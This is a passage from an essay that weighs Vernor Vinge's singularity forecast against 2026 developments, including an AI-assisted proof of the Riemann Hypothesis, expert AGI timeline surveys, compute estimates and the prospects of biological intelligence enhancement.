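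People contributed much more to some results than to others. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarizes a *Quanta* article that contrasts Alpöge's months of expert guidance with 377 results OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. Alpöge's proof is a success for what Vinge called intelligence amplification, while AI alone deserves the credit for most of OpenAI's results.

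Nobody can yet explain the Riemann proof fully in ordinary mathematical language. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein (2026) used three AI systems to draft a 265-page guide within two days. He offers it as a work in progress in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, and it rests on 13 statements that it doesn't prove. Hanson argued that people could understand at least some of a better mind's thinking. The proof will be a good test of this, because so far the main obstacle seems to be its length.

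People are still better than AI at most physical work, such as nursing a patient or running an unfamiliar experiment. Scientists surveyed by Codreanu and colleagues found AI less useful in the laboratory than for their other work. In the Penn State study, pairs of people tended to be more creative than people working with AI. Alpöge's months of guidance suggest that an expert could still add something the AI lacked on the hardest problems.

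### Has AI crossed the threshold?

The threshold covers most intellectual work, so outdoing everyone at one kind is not enough. Otherwise, chess programs would have crossed it in the 1990s. Superiority in mathematics is much stronger evidence, because mathematics draws on abilities that many other fields use, but AI has not yet shown the same superiority across most intellectual work. It is close enough that informed people could disagree about whether it has crossed the threshold.

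A network may already qualify as a superhuman intelligence, if a man and a program count as one mind. Together, Alpöge and Claude proved something that no person had managed to prove in 167 years. That gives them a stronger claim than a large company, which mostly does things that enough ordinary people could do.

AI has not crossed the highest threshold, set by Genewein and colleagues, which is to reliably outperform tens of thousands of coordinated experts. The Riemann proof succeeded where generations of mathematicians had failed, but one such success doesn't show that AI can do this reliably.

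METR's measurements show that AI is helping to improve AI, but they don't show the runaway that Yudkowsky's definition requires. The definition based on unpredictability has slightly better support, because experts were so wrong about the Millennium problems, though they may just have been bad at forecasting mathematics. As for the rate of change, mathematicians have had an extraordinary year, but the world economy is still growing by only about 3 per cent a year.

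### Was Vinge right?

*Vernor Vinge*, a page in the online prediction archive Boys Who Cried AI, marks Vinge's forecast as wrong because the thirty years from 1993 ended in 2023 without superhuman intelligence. That verdict is fair for the thirty-year deadline alone. But the sentence the archive quotes predicted only that people would have "the technological means" by then, which is too vague to mark right or wrong. The range Vinge gave in the same essay, 2005 to 2030, is a better test, and it has not ended.

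Other well-known dates are later, but they refer to different events.

| Forecast | Date | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Vinge, 1993 | 2005 to 2030 | The first greater-than-human intelligence |
| Bostrom, 1998 | By about 2033 | An AI much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 2045 | Machine intelligence a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence |
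| AI experts, 2026 | 2050 (median) | General agreement that AI can outperform excellent professionals in every desk job |
| Superforecasters, 2026 | 2047 (median) | The same |

Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, used a more demanding standard than Vinge but expected AI to meet it only slightly later. In *The Singularity Is Near*, cited in *Technological singularity*, Kurzweil predicted an enormous expansion of intelligence in 2045. He expected a machine to match human intelligence earlier, by 2029, so he and Vinge disagreed much less than their best-known dates suggest.

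The last two rows come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The institute asked experts and superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of predicting events) when most of its panel would agree that AGI exists. It defined AGI as an AI that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour.

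This bar is lower than Vinge's in one way, since about one professional in ten is already at or above the 90th percentile. It is much higher in other ways, because an AI that made better discoveries than any living scientist would still fail to meet it if it were too expensive or gave only mediocre tax advice.

The medians are also conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the typical expert thought 80 per cent likely. On that condition, the experts gave a 25 per cent chance that it would come by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. Without it, the chance reaches 50 per cent only in about 2057.

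The experts probably put the date too late. They answered in April and May 2026, before AI had solved either Millennium problem. They and the superforecasters also predicted that, by the end of the year, the best AI would succeed 80 per cent of the time on software tasks that take an expert about three and a half hours. A model had already reached three hours and six minutes on that measure before the survey closed. Other forecasts have also been moving earlier. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), for example, reports a slight shift in another group's model.

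Progress in mathematics may make AI's overall progress look faster than it is, because a computer can check a proof and give an AI immediate feedback. No program can do the same for a legal strategy or a theory of history. AI could therefore spend years far ahead of people in mathematics and programming but behind them in other fields. This is the most likely way for Vinge's forecast to fail. But AI already does many kinds of intellectual work well, it is improving faster than before, and the forecast runs until the end of 2030.

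Vinge's reasoning about hardware has also held up. He thought the software would be tricky, so machines would need hardware substantially more powerful than a brain before they could match one. In 2020 the researcher Joseph Carlsmith estimated that about 10¹⁵ calculations a second would probably be enough to match the human brain. A single advanced AI chip can now do roughly that many, and companies train their models on more than 100,000 such chips.

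Vinge was less successful at predicting the routes. In 1993 he thought amplifying human intelligence would very likely be easier than building AI, and in 1998 he ranked a network of small devices first. Most of the progress has instead come from very large models in data centres.

### If AI comes first

Superhuman AI could make biological enhancement irrelevant. *Superintelligence 5*, part of a reading guide to Bostrom's book, lists the advantages of digital minds. Their components can be ten million times faster than neurons and can communicate about two million times faster. They don't have to fit inside a skull, and their owners can copy and edit them. According to *SRG 4*, another part of the guide, genetics might eventually produce a population whose average member is smarter than anyone who has ever lived. But that population would add little to the world's research if such digital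 minds already existed.

The best evidence that the biological routes are irrelevant is how slow they are. The child selected in 2027 turns 25 two years after the experts' median date for AGI, and she would have only a few extra IQ points. The first child from ten rounds of laboratory selection turns 25 in 2063 at the earliest. However, the experts' figures imply a chance of about 40 per cent that AGI will not have arrived by then. That chance is too high to call the biological routes pointless, unless the experts greatly overestimate it.

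AI could also speed up the biological route. Conception already uses deep-learning models to compare its cells with those of human ovaries. In 2025 Google DeepMind introduced AlphaGenome, which predicts how changing a single letter of DNA affects the activity of genes. Anyone editing genes to raise intelligence needs to know which variants actually affect it, and tools like this could help find them.

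Faster research wouldn't shorten the genetic route much, though. In the timetable for iterated selection, laboratory work takes about ten of the 37 years, and pregnancy and growing up take the rest. If AI made the laboratory work ten times faster, the child would turn 25 in 2053 instead of 2063.

Emulation could gain far more, because it doesn't have to wait for a child to grow up. People could never check a map of a whole human brain by hand, so emulation probably depends on AI that can do nearly all the checking. An AI that good might not be superhuman, but its existence would make it very hard for emulation to come first.

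People may want enhancement even if they no longer need it for research. Vinge (2010), in *The Technological Singularity*, described humans and their near-term enhancements as a kind of "first-mover", able to keep up with early events and perhaps influence them. Implants for adults, if they worked, would be better than genetics for influencing those events, because the people making the decisions could use them. Parents might also want cleverer children for the children's own sake, just as people still learn chess although no one can beat the best programs.
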